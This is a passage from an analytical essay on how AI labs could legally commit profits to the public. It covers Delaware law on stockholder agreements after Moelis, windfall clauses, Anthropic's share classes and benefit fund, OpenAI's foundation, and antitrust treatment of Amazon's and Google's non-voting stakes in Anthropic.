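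The Moelis litigation was about how far a company can restrict its board by contract. Before the investment bank Moelis & Company went public in 2014, it signed an agreement requiring its board to get the consent of its founder, Ken Moelis, for eighteen categories of action. A pension fund sued in 2023, and in February 2024 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held most of the challenged terms invalid under section 141(a). He held that the section applies to internal governance arrangements but not to external commercial agreements, according to *W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co*, an account of the case by the Delaware law firm Potter Anderson.

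Many companies had similar agreements, and the legislature reacted within months. It added section 122(18), which lets a company contract with current or prospective stockholders to restrict its actions, or to require someone's consent before it acts. The board decides what the company must receive in return. The contract cannot include a provision that would be illegal even in the company's charter. The amendment did not apply to lawsuits already pending, so the Moelis case continued under the old law.

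In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision without deciding whether the agreement had violated section 141(a). *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) explains that the company could lawfully have put the same terms in its charter. The terms were therefore at most "voidable", meaning they stood unless someone challenged them in time, rather than "void", meaning they never had any effect. The pension fund had waited nine years to sue, and the usual limit is three. It argued that the agreement was a continuing wrong, but the court held that any wrong was complete when the parties signed.

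Laster (2026) applied the new test that June in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc* and called the changes "welcome". Goosehead's founders had kept the right to approve major decisions, including the choice of senior officers, as long as they held 10% of the shares. The share price fell more than 21% in a day when the company made their thirty-year-old son its chief financial officer. In the settlement that Laster approved, the founders kept a narrower veto, which the board may override if it reasonably decides that its fiduciary duties require it to.

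A simple promise to pay a charity under a set formula looks much more like a commercial agreement than internal governance, so it should bind later boards with or without the 2024 amendment. The risk that it won't bind them grows if the contract also lets the charity veto dividends or choose directors, but the charity could then rely on the amendment if it held shares and signed as a stockholder. In either case, the directors who sign still owe fiduciary duties, because the amendment concerns what a company has the power to agree to, not whether the agreement is wise.

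The ruling on delay may help a windfall clause even more. Suppose lab A signs one in 2026, announces it, and first owes money in 2040. A stockholder who sued then would be about eleven years late if the court treated the signing as the only wrong, as it did in the Moelis case. O'Keefe and colleagues predicted in 2020 that a clause would be hard to challenge long after signing. But a later decision to raise the rate or extend the contract would be a new act that stockholders could challenge.

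A board might want to add an escape clause like Goosehead's, which would excuse its successors from paying if their fiduciary duties forbade it. The clause would reassure today's stockholders but make the promise nearly worthless. In 2040 the board would have strong reason to conclude that giving away $264 billion was inconsistent with its duties, and the charity would have to prove in court that this conclusion was unreasonable.

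### Who can enforce a promise, and who can undo it

Bova and colleagues point out that a windfall clause can change how labs behave only if the labs find one another's commitments credible. That credibility depends largely on the form of the promise.

| Form of promise | Who can enforce it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Press statement | Usually nobody, though investors may sue if it misled them | The board |
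| Contract with the recipient | The recipient | The company and the recipient together |
| Contract among the labs | The other labs, and the recipient if the contract gives it rights | All the labs together, or a court that finds it unlawful |
| Charter provision | Stockholders | The board and a majority of the voting shares |

Anthropic's October pledge is harder to withdraw than a press statement because the company plans to transfer shares, but it leaves the company largely in control. The shares would go to a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this over a conventional charity so that it could switch between forms of giving. The announcement gives no outside group a right to the money. If informed stockholders approve the pledge, it will be harder to challenge as too generous, but their approval would not help anyone who thought Anthropic had later given too little.

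A *contract with the recipient* gives someone outside the company both the right and a reason to sue. Courts generally enforce bargains but not promises of gifts, so to make the contract valid, the recipient should give something in return, which lawyers call *consideration*. *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause* asks what would count as good consideration and whether a promise of a pure gift could be enforceable anyway. As consideration, a charity might license its name to the company or agree to publish audited reports. Some American courts also enforce promises to charities that have relied on them, for example by starting construction of a building, but a lab that wants to be believed should not rely on that doctrine.

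The contract also has to prevent companies from evading the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a company could not do so by paying out its windfall as dividends first, because Delaware companies may pay dividends only from what remains after their liabilities, including the debt to the charity. They also doubt that a company would gain by selling its AI business to one that had not signed, since the price would count as profit and trigger the clause. But the clause would collect much less from an early sale. If a lab sold its business for a profit of $900 billion, years before any windfall, it would owe less than $8 billion under the 2020 schedule, and the buyer would owe nothing on the trillions it later earned. The contract should therefore bar a sale unless the buyer accepts the clause.

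If the company refuses to pay, the recipient can sue for the sum due under the formula, as any creditor could. A claim is harder when the person suing is not the one who was supposed to receive the money. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* examines damages and orders to perform under English law, and notes that other common-law countries have broadly similar rules. Damages compensate for a loss, and labs B and C lose little or nothing if lab A fails to send money to a malaria charity. But courts can sometimes order the payment itself. In *Beswick v. Beswick* (1967), a coal merchant had sold his business to his nephew, who promised that after the merchant died he would pay the widow £5 a week. The nephew stopped after one payment. Britain's House of Lords ordered him to pay the widow, because the merchant's estate would have received almost nothing in damages.

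A *charter provision* binds every later board until the company amends the charter. But ordinarily only stockholders can enforce it, and they would gain most from repealing it. At Anthropic, the seven co-founders will control 50.1% of the vote on most stockholder matters after the listing, so they could probably supply the majority for an amendment if the board proposed one. The company can make repeal harder by requiring a larger majority or by giving a separate class of shares a veto.

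A *contract among the labs* has advantages for enforcement. Each promise is consideration for the others, so the charity doesn't have to give anything in return. The other labs have the money to sue, understand the industry's accounts and can tell when a competitor is hiding profits. If A alone earns a windfall, B and C have a strong commercial reason to make it pay. The labs can also make the charity an intended beneficiary of the contract, which would generally let it sue too.

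But the labs can't be relied on to enforce a promise that costs them all money. If all three earn a windfall at once, each would save billions by cancelling the pact, and they could agree to do so unless the charity had already acquired rights of its own. If only A earns a windfall, the other labs would have reasons to enforce the pact, but those same reasons would worry antitrust authorities. B would be using the contract to take money from its strongest competitor, and it would need access to A's accounts to do so.

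The promises that make the contract enforceable would also be direct evidence of an agreement, which a plaintiff must prove under section 1 of the Sherman Act. If a court found the pact unlawful, it would refuse to enforce the offending terms, as happened to the Las Vegas Sun, whose competitor stopped printing it. In 2040, lab A might have the strongest reason to challenge the pact, because it could avoid paying $264 billion if the court ruled the pact illegal.

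Separate contracts with independent charities would avoid most of these problems. State attorneys general supervise charities and could sue trustees who forgave a lab's debt for nothing in return. Each lab would be firmly bound, but none could be sure that its rivals would sign, and seeking that assurance from them would bring back the antitrust risk.

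## Shares that carry profits without votes

A lab can also share its profits by making the recipient a part-owner. Shares can gain value long before the company earns a windfall, and a charity that needs money early can sell some. The founders may worry, however, that a charity with votes would interfere in how the lab develops AI. Non-voting shares remove that worry, but they leave the charity dependent on decisions it can't influence.

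### How a charter separates votes from money

A Delaware share carries one vote unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Section 151 of the state's corporation law lets the charter create classes of shares with more votes, fewer votes or none, and with different claims on profits. A charter can also create shares that carry votes but no claim on profits. In *Providence & Worcester v. Baker* (1977), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a railway company's charter that gave each stockholder one vote for each of the first 50 shares and one for every 20 shares after that. Someone with 1,050 shares had 100 votes.

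Holders of non-voting shares still vote on some changes to their own class. Under section 242(b)(2), a majority of the class must separately approve a charter amendment that would adversely change its "powers, preferences, or special rights". The class also votes on a change to its number of authorised shares, unless the charter removes that vote. If lab A's charter gives voting and non-voting shares equal dividends, A's voting stockholders could not halve the non-voting dividend without the non-voting class's approval.

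This protection is narrow. Fox and Snap amended their charters to shield senior officers from some suits for damages, and neither company held a separate vote of its non-voting class. Stockholders complained that they had lost a right to sue, but in 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the companies because every stockholder has that right and it was not special to the class. By the same reasoning, a charity with non-voting shares would probably have no vote if lab A gave up its public benefit status. It would also have no vote on most mergers, though it could generally ask a court to set a fair price for its shares if the buyer paid cash.

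Directors still owe fiduciary duties to non-voting stockholders, who can inspect certain company records for a proper purpose. An equal-dividend clause is also an important protection for them, because it stops the founders from paying dividends only to themselves.

### When the money reaches stockholders

Under section 170, a Delaware company may pay dividends from its *surplus*, which is roughly its assets minus its debts and its stated capital, an amount the company sets when it issues stock. If lab A has assets of $300 billion, debts of $180 billion and stated capital of $1 billion, its surplus is $119 billion. In *Klang v. Smith's Food & Drug Centers* (1997), the Delaware Supreme Court let a board rely on the current value of the company's assets instead of balance-sheet figures. A company with no surplus may still pay dividends from its profits for the current or previous year. Directors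 who negligently approve an unlawful dividend can be personally liable for it.

Within these limits, the board decides whether to pay a dividend, and Delaware courts order one only if withholding it amounts to fraud or a gross abuse of discretion. Such orders are rare, which is partly why the one against Henry Ford is famous. Once the board declares a dividend, though, the company owes it as a debt.

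Stockholders in a fast-growing AI company may wait a long time for dividends. Mowshowitz titled a section of his review of Anthropic's filing "There Will Be No Dividends". *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) put the company's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September. Suppliers and lenders collect what the company owes them before stockholders can expect anything.

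A charity might try to avoid the wait by negotiating for *redemption*, a promise that the company will buy back the charity's shares at a set price. In *SV Investment Partners v. ThoughtWorks* (2010), an investor paid $26.6 million for preferred shares in a software company. After five years, the company had to redeem them out of "funds legally available". It bought back only $4.1 million worth, and the investor demanded about $67 million, arguing that the company had enough surplus on paper. The Delaware Court of Chancery ruled against the investor because the company could not find that much cash without endangering its own survival. A lab worth a trillion dollars could resist redemption on the same grounds if it had already committed its cash to data centres.

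A windfall clause avoids the wait for a dividend, because the company owes the money whether or not its board declares one. Issuing more shares also doesn't reduce the claim. If lab A doubles its number of shares, a charity with 5% of them falls to 2.5% unless it buys more, but a charity with a contract for 5% of profits is still owed 5%. If A goes bankrupt, the contract claim ranks alongside A's other unsecured debts, ahead of every stockholder.

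The shares do better than the contract if A becomes valuable before it becomes profitable. If someone buys A for $1 trillion in its tenth year of losses, 5% of the shares is worth $50 billion, while the contract pays nothing unless its formula covers the sale. Shares also have no payment trigger for a company to evade. A charity that doubted both that the lab would pay dividends and that its accounting was reliable would want some shares and some contract rights.

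### Anthropic's five classes

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its October filing described five classes of common stock and called the structure "novel".

| Class | Votes | Economic rights | Holder | Conversion or expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Full | Public investors, co-founders and others | Does not convert |
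| E | Only on certain limited matters | None | Employees other than the co-founders | Ends if the holder joins a rival |
| F | 50.1% of the general vote | None | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | Ends once fewer than three co-founders have remained in that company for 90 days |
| N | None, except where the law requires one | Same as Class A | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and the public benefit fund | Generally becomes Class A on transfer to an unaffiliated holder |
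| T | Elects and removes a majority of directors, with no general vote | None | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No expiry date |

Three of the five classes therefore give their holders power but no money. Classes F and T each consist of a single share. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that selling more Class A shares doesn't weaken the Class F share, because it always has 50.1% of the general vote. If a majority of the co-founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders.

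According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the co-founders each own about 240 million Class A shares. Together they have about 9% of the company's economic rights after the listing, but 50.1% of the general vote. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they all did so, they would keep about 2% of the company and the same share of the vote. The filing warns buyers of Class A shares that their votes will rarely change a result.

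The general vote elects only three of the seven directors, and the trust elects the other four. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described an earlier stage, when the trust would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. The trustees choose their own successors. The filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, and they influence the company mainly through the directors they pick.

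It is uncertain how secure the trust's power is. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, reported that under the charter in force before the listing, converting Class T into ordinary shares required the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several other classes. But Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the co-founders and employees together overrule the trust. This would make Class E more important than its lack of economic rights suggests. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a competitor, so they could no longer help overrule the trust.

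Investors have accepted unequal votes. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of the most promising companies find it easiest to insist on unequal votes, so these returns don't show that unequal votes make companies better.

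### A fund inside the company

Lichtenberg reports that by the time of the October filing, Anthropic had put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. At the offering price of $83, the shares were worth about $70 billion. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. If it were a charity, it would be one of the largest charitable endowments in the world.

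A company that gives shares to its own subsidiary still owns them indirectly. If Anthropic paid a $10 billion dividend, about $460 million would go to the fund, which Anthropic would still own. If another company bought Anthropic, it would also acquire the fund, and merger agreements commonly cancel shares that the target holds in itself. Until shares or cash leave the fund, Anthropic's other stockholders together have an indirect claim on everything in it.

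No outsider can compel the fund to pay. A charity that hopes for a grant has no contract and owns no shares. State attorneys general can sue when trustees misuse a charity's assets, but an ordinary subsidiary's assets belong to its parent, even if the parent has announced generous plans for them. The fund could in theory sue Anthropic to enforce its rights as a stockholder, but Anthropic controls the fund. Stockholders with a large enough stake could argue that the directors failed to balance the interests they must consider, but the directors would have a strong defence if they had considered the question and decided to wait.

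If the fund gave 10 million shares to an independent malaria charity, the charity would own them outright, and Anthropic could not take them back even if a later board preferred to spend on research. The charity could sell the shares for cash without waiting for a dividend, and it could sue as a stockholder.

The charity would also receive ordinary voting shares unless the charter treats gifts differently, because Class N generally converts into Class A on a transfer to an unaffiliated holder. While the fund holds the shares, their lack of votes matters little, because section 160 already prevents a Delaware company from voting its own shares through a corporation it controls. A court would probably apply the same rule to a limited liability company. The conversion would matter little to the founders, since new Class A shares only divide the other 49.9% of the votes among more shares.

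Anthropic could also ask recipients to give up their votes by contract. Rijo reports that two charities which own Anthropic shares have granted irrevocable proxies, which let the chief executive vote the shares for them. A charity that only wants money for malaria nets may not mind losing its votes, but one that received shares because AI had harmed the people it serves might mind a good deal.

The flexibility that Anthropic wanted from a subsidiary is valuable. The fund could make large donations to non-profits or pay particular groups of people directly. Nobody knows yet whether AI will cause mass unemployment, and a charter written in 2026 for retraining workers could seem misdirected by 2035. But the same flexibility lets the company do nothing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported three days after the announcement that Anthropic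 had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its support.

An independent charity with broad purposes could be almost as flexible. It could pay displaced workers one year and fund vaccines the next, and its trustees would have a duty to use the money for the charity's purposes. Recipients should worry most that Anthropic will change its mind about giving at all, and this arrangement would remove its power to do so.

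### How large the fund could become

According to the announcement, the board may add 2% to the fund's stake "for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline". *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026), a machine-written commentary from The Stochastic Parrot, notes that this wording allows two readings and that the announcement did not state the baseline.

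On one reading, each 50% rise is measured from the level where the last one ended, so the fund gains 2 percentage points when the company's value reaches 1.5 times the baseline, then 2.25 times, then about 3.4 times. On the other reading, every step equals half the original baseline, so the fund gains at 1.5 times, 2 times, 2.5 times and so on. The table assumes that the board approves every step and that nothing else dilutes the fund.

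| Value relative to the baseline | Stake if steps compound | Stake if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | 7% | 9% |
| 4 | 11% | 17% |
| 10 | 15% | 41% |

If the baseline were $1 trillion and the company's value quadrupled, the fund would hold $440 billion on the first reading and $680 billion on the second. The $240 billion difference is more than three times what the fund's shares were worth at the listing.

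The announcement's wording slightly favors the second reading, without compounding, because it measures every increase from a single baseline. But under that reading, the fund would own 51% of the company at 12.5 times the baseline and all of it at 25 times. A board that planned for transformative AI would probably have considered a 25-fold rise possible, and stockholders are unlikely to have meant to approve a rule that would leave them with nothing. With compounding, the fund would not reach 51% until the value had risen more than 11,000-fold. The compounding reading therefore seems likelier, but $240 billion depends on the answer, and only the fund's governing terms could settle it.

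Under either reading, the rule is a plan to give more, with each step at the board's discretion. A future board could skip every step without breaking the announced terms, whereas a windfall clause is a promise to give. The directors whom the trust elects are the best protection against this, since they form a majority and the trustees who choose them have no financial stake. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was once a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. But the trustees could reasonably think $40 billion would be better spent on safety research or computing power than on another step.

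Each step would dilute the other stockholders. Suppose the company has 100 shares, five of them in the fund. To raise the fund's stake to 11% with new shares, the company must issue about 6.7 shares, and to reach 17% it must issue about 14.5. The other holders' share of the company falls from 95% to 89% or 83%, so they lose roughly 6% or 13% of their claim, but only after the company has quadrupled in value. This resembles the argument for promising a windfall early, except that the board can wait to see the windfall before it decides.

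New share sales also dilute the fund's stake. If its 846.8 million shares were exactly 5% of the company, Anthropic had about 16.9 billion shares before the listing. Anthropic then sold about 1.10 billion new Class A shares to the public and 313 million new Class N shares to seven technology companies (Anthropic 2026). That brought the total to roughly 18.35 billion shares and reduced the fund's stake to 4.6%. The stake would be smaller still if the earlier count left out notes that converted into shares at the listing.

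The smaller percentage did not make the fund poorer, because Anthropic received about $117.6 billion, before fees, for the new shares. The fund's stake would lose value if Anthropic issued shares for less than they were worth. The fund's percentage would also fall further below the advertised 5% if the company kept paying staff and suppliers in stock, because the fund owns a fixed number of shares. A careful recipient would ask for a clause that topped up its stake after each share issue.

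Issuing new shares also complicates the growth rule. If "value" means the total worth of all the shares, Anthropic moved towards the next step by selling stock, since the offering added about 8% to the company's value without raising the price of any existing share. Measuring the price per share would avoid this, but each step would take longer to reach.

### OpenAI's foundation, warrant and former cap

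OpenAI's main recipient already exists as a separate organisation. When the company restructured in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business, a stake then worth about $130 billion. OpenAI has since sold more shares to investors, so the percentage is probably lower now, though each share is worth more.

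The foundation has voting rights as well as a financial stake. It appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them. It is also a charity, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California can act if its directors neglect its purposes. This gives the public a representative with legal standing, which the beneficiaries of Anthropic's fund lack. The main weakness is that almost all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring, so they would have to decide whether the charity should challenge their own actions as company directors.

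The foundation also received a *warrant*, a right to get more shares later. It takes effect if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 16.6% a year. Unlike Anthropic's steps, the warrant belongs to someone outside the company and doesn't depend on a later board decision. But the foundation gets no extra shares if the price rises only ninefold, and OpenAI described the additional equity only as "significant" when it announced the deal.

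The restructuring replaced a cap that could have given the non-profit much more than its 26% stake. OpenAI's first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and anything beyond the investors' caps belonged to the non-profit. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion, all with a 100-times cap, so that they could take at most $1 trillion. Ignoring what staff would receive, an eventual payout of $5 trillion would give the non-profit $4 trillion under the cap but $1.3 trillion from the stake. A payout of $500 billion would give it nothing under the cap and $130 billion from the stake.

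The two designs pay the same at about $1.35 trillion. The cap was therefore a windfall clause with a very high threshold and a top rate of 100%, while the stake also pays if the company has only ordinary success. A foundation that wanted to start curing diseases this decade would prefer the stake. People who think transformative AI is likely, and worry mostly about who would own the results, have good reason to regret that the stake replaced the cap.

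OpenAI's history also shows that formal control may mean little when staff disagree. According to Fortune (2026), non-profit directors controlled the for-profit business before the restructuring and fired Sam Altman in November 2023, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but the company would have been worth very little to the non-profit if its staff had moved to Microsoft.

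Fortune compares that arrangement with Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, whose independent board kept authority over its social mission after Unilever bought it. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever's shares fell 8% in a week, and seven American states sold almost $1 billion of pension holdings. Some of the fall came from Unilever's warning to investors that week about rising costs. Still, people who control a company but own little of it can cause large losses for its shareholders, and investors in Anthropic accept that risk with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

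### Bosch and Patagonia

Two older businesses separate profits from votes almost completely. The Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charitable foundation, owns about 94% of the German engineering company Bosch but has no votes. A separate body, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, has about 93% of the votes and almost no economic interest. Its members include current and former leaders of the company. Bosch has had roughly this structure since 1964.

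Patagonia, an American maker of outdoor clothing, adopted a similar structure in 2022. The founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave all the non-voting shares, 98% of the total, to the Holdfast Collective, a non-profit that fights climate change. They put the voting shares, the other 2%, into the Patagonia Purpose Trust, which the family helps guide. Holdfast receives whatever profit the company does not reinvest. At the time, the company was worth about $3 billion and expected to pay Holdfast about $100 million in a typical year. At the same yield, the shares in Anthropic's fund would pay about $2.3 billion a year.

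The recipients in both cases depend on others to declare dividends. Bosch reinvests most of its earnings, and its foundation can't vote for a bigger payout. But the people with the votes can't keep the money for themselves, because they own almost none of the economic rights. Almost all of what Bosch pays out goes to charity, so its managers have little to gain personally from choosing one kind of owner over another. They may still prefer a larger company to a larger dividend, as managers usually do.

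An AI lab would struggle to copy this structure in full. Bosch and Patagonia funded their growth mainly from their own profits, whereas a leading lab needs tens of billions of dollars from investors who expect a return. If a foundation had owned 94% of Anthropic, the company would have had little equity to sell them. The structure could still work for a minority stake, and legally separating the company from the recipient costs the same whether the recipient holds 5% or 94%.

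### Whom each design protects

Class F protects Anthropic's co-founders better than any comparable arrangement protects a recipient of profits. Further share sales do not dilute it, it survives even if the co-founders give away nearly all their wealth, and outside stockholders cannot vote it away while the co-founders remain united. Anthropic's fund has none of these protections. The company can dilute the fund, controls its decisions, and could wind it up.

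Recipients arguably benefit from the founders' secure control. A founder who controls a company through ordinary shares loses some control with every share donated, and so has a reason to delay. With Class F, a founder can give away a billion dollars of stock without losing any control. The seven pledges of 80% may therefore be easier to keep. At the offering price they cover about $112 billion, more than the fund itself. But removing this obstacle to giving does not give anyone a right to receive anything.

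OpenAI's foundation is the best protected recipient, at least on paper, because it owns shares, can replace directors and answers to public officials. That arrangement also gives its leaders two roles that can conflict. The recipients of Patagonia's and Bosch's profits have no power over the companies, but they own their shares, and nobody can redirect those shares to another purpose by changing a subsidiary's rules.

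Anthropic could offer similar protection without giving up any control. It could transfer the 846.8 million shares to an independent charity and, if the founders objected to giving up even a few percent of the vote, change the charter to keep donated shares non-voting. If the charity had its own class of shares, the section 242 vote would then protect its equal right to dividends. In the existing Class N, the charity would have to rely on Amazon and Google, which hold far more shares and could outvote it.

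## One fund or rival owning part of several labs

Amazon and Google own far more of Anthropic than its public benefit fund does, and both also sell AI models that compete with Claude. Their Class N shares carry no vote, so neither company can use them to choose Anthropic's directors. But both gain when Anthropic's profits rise, which may change how hard they compete with it. A public fund with shares in every lab would raise a related concern, even if the labs had never made a pact.

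### When buying part of a company is unlawful

The main US statute on such stakes is section 7 of the Clayton Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Acquisition by one corporation of stock of another* (2024). It bars a business from acquiring "the whole or any part" of another's stock if the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The word "may" means the government can sue before anyone has paid a higher price. The statute sets no minimum percentage. In *United States v. du Pont* (1957), the Supreme Court held that du Pont's 23% stake in General Motors, bought about forty years earlier, was unlawful because it had helped du Pont become the carmaker's main supplier of paint and fabric.

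Section 7 has an exception for someone who buys stock "solely for investment" and does not use it, "by voting or otherwise", to lessen competition. A court applied it to the investor Kirk Kerkorian, who owned 48% of the film studio MGM and wanted 25% of a rival, Columbia Pictures. He had signed a three-year agreement limiting his influence over Columbia, and the court held that he was only investing. Google would have more trouble making that argument, because it supplies Anthropic with computing power as well as owning its shares, much as du Pont supplied General Motors.

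A separate statute, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, requires companies to report large share purchases to the FTC and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days. It covers "voting securities", so buyers of purely non-voting shares do not have to file. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acquisitions of convertible voting securities* also exempts purchases of securities that gain votes only when they convert, though the conversion itself may require a filing. But in 2001 FTC staff advised that shares labeled non-voting count as voting if their holder has a contractual right to name a majority of the board.

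This exemption only spares the buyer from giving notice. The authorities can still challenge the purchase under section 7, but they may learn about it from news reports and have to undo it afterwards.

### The Kentucky dairies

*United States v. Dairy Farmers of America* (2005) is the leading case on whether a stake without votes can lessen competition. *Partial Acquisitions After Dairy Farmers* (Krauss and Cronheim, 2006) recounts that a large farmers' cooperative owned half of each of two dairies that sold milk to schools in Kentucky and Tennessee. The two dairies were the only bidders in 42 school districts and had just one competitor in 49 others. Both had pleaded guilty in 1992 to rigging bids for school milk.

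The cooperative's original contract with the second dairy, Southern Belle, gave the cooperative votes and some say over spending and hiring. After the government sued, the cooperative exchanged its interest for a non-voting one, and the next day it asked the judge to end the case. The judge agreed, reasoning that there had to be "some mechanism" by which the stake would harm competition, and that there was none if the owner had no control.

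The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky and nearby states, reversed, holding that the judge should have examined the original contract too. It wrote of the revised contract that "even without control or influence, an acquisition may still lessen competition". The cooperative and the partner that ran Southern Belle both stood to gain if the dairies competed less. The cooperative had also financed Southern Belle, which might give it leverage that its shares did not.

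The court sent the case back for trial, but the parties settled. In the final judgment (Department of Justice, 2007), the cooperative agreed to sell its interest but maintained that it had good defences. No court therefore found that the non-voting stake was unlawful, and the facts were unusually bad for the cooperative. Krauss and Cronheim also criticise the appeals court for barely explaining how aligned interests would lead to higher prices. Still, under the decision, a company cannot end a section 7 case merely by giving up its votes, at least in that court.

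The two US antitrust agencies have differed on remedies. Krauss and Cronheim found that the Justice Department tended to insist that a company sell its stake, whereas the FTC was more willing to let the company keep the stake as a financial interest if it gave up its votes and board seats. The Supreme Court took the stricter view in du Pont's case in 1961. A lower court had ordered du Pont to pass its votes to its own stockholders, but the Supreme Court held that this was not enough, partly because those stockholders had the same interests as du Pont.

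### The stakes in Anthropic

The table shows the holdings of four technology companies after the November 2026 offering. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) takes the figures from the final prospectus.

| Holder | Share of outstanding stock | Value at $83 a share | Other business with or against Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | $161 billion | Nova models, cloud computing |
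| Google | 13.4% | $147 billion | Gemini models, cloud computing |
| Nvidia | 0.91% | $10 billion | AI chips |
| Microsoft | 0.09% | $1 billion | Copilot, cloud computing, a large stake in OpenAI |

Anthropic later sold the underwriters 147 million extra shares, which reduced Amazon's and Google's percentages by about 0.1 points each. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that a contract caps Google's stake at 15%. Amazon could go much higher. It also holds notes that it can convert into about 1.5 billion more shares, which would bring its stake to 23.6%, but a 12% ownership cap limits how many it may convert at any time. (The cap presumably uses a broader share count, since Amazon already has 14.6% of the shares outstanding.)

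These companies also have commercial ties to Anthropic. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a fee. Anthropic warned investors that this gives the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms".

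Zinner points out that the suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not, such as control over when Anthropic can draw some financing. Google, for instance, may still provide another $10 billion. Zinner adds that having these rights doesn't show that the suppliers have used them to pressure Anthropic. But after *Dairy Farmers*, a plaintiff would cite the rights, because they resemble the leverage that the appeals court thought a financier might have.

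### Measuring a silent stake

Economists commonly measure concentration with the *Herfindahl-Hirschman index*, the sum of the squares of all companies' market shares. Five companies with 20% each give 5 × 20², or 2,000 points, and a monopoly gives 10,000. In 2000 Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop described how to adjust the index when one competitor owns part of another. A silent stake, which brings profit but no influence, adds the size of the stake multiplied by both companies' market shares.

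Suppose, for illustration, that Google has 20% of a market and Anthropic has 30%. Google's 13.4% stake adds 0.134 × 20 × 30, or about 80 points. A full merger would add 2 × 20 × 30, or 1,200, so the silent stake adds about a fifteenth as much. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US agencies presume harm when a merger adds more than 100 points and leaves the index above 1,800, but they set no such threshold for silent stakes.

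The 80 points measure a change in Google's incentives. Google would normally lose all the profit on a customer who left Gemini for Claude, but with the stake it recovers 13.4 cents of every dollar that Anthropic earns from that customer. In the model behind the index, companies sell similar products and choose how much to sell. Google's profit margin, as a fraction of its price, is

(*g* + 0.134*a*) / *e*

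where *g* and *a* are Google's and Anthropic's market shares, and *e* is the percentage by which total sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If *e* is 2, the stake raises Google's margin from 10% to about 12%. Averaged over all sales in the market, the increase is 0.4 percentage points, which is 80 divided by 10,000 and then by 2.

The earlier pricing example gives a similar result. Two identical labs with no ties each charged 33.3. If the first owned a silent 13.4% stake in the second, it would charge 34.5, and the second would respond by charging 33.6, even though it owned no stake in the first.

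A stake of the same size can do far more harm if it carries votes. If 13.4% of the shares somehow gave Google full control of Anthropic, the adjusted index would rise by about 4,560 points, nearly four times as much as in a merger. Google could then make Anthropic raise its prices to send customers to Gemini, while bearing only 13.4% of Anthropic's losses. This is a strong argument for the non-voting class, which removes most of the danger but not the 80-point rise in the index.

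The 80-point figure is a rough estimate. Google's 13.4% is its share of the 13.2 billion shares outstanding. Including stock options and Amazon's notes raises the count to about 18.1 billion, which is also the basis for describing Anthropic's fund as about 5% of the company. On that count, Google owns 9.8% and the addition falls to 59 points. Market shares matter as much as the size of the stake. If Amazon's own models had only 2% of the market, its 14.6% stake in Anthropic would add about 9 points. Microsoft's stake in Anthropic is so small that it adds almost nothing, but Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring. With the same illustrative market shares, that stake would add 162 points.

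The index also leaves out contracts. When a customer leaves Gemini for Claude but buys Claude through Google's cloud, Google collects a fee as well as its share of the profit, so it loses less than the formula implies. And the index covers only prices, while AI labs compete largely over whose next model will be better. The 80 points therefore don't include the stake's effect on that competition. The stake might weaken Google's incentive to overtake Claude, or the money might let Anthropic build a model that forces Google to work harder.

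### How the authorities reviewed the partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information on their partnerships. None of the companies had reported the deals in advance. Weber and Levesque explain in *Cloud service-AI partnerships* that Amazon and Google had bought convertible notes, which require no filing until they convert into shares.

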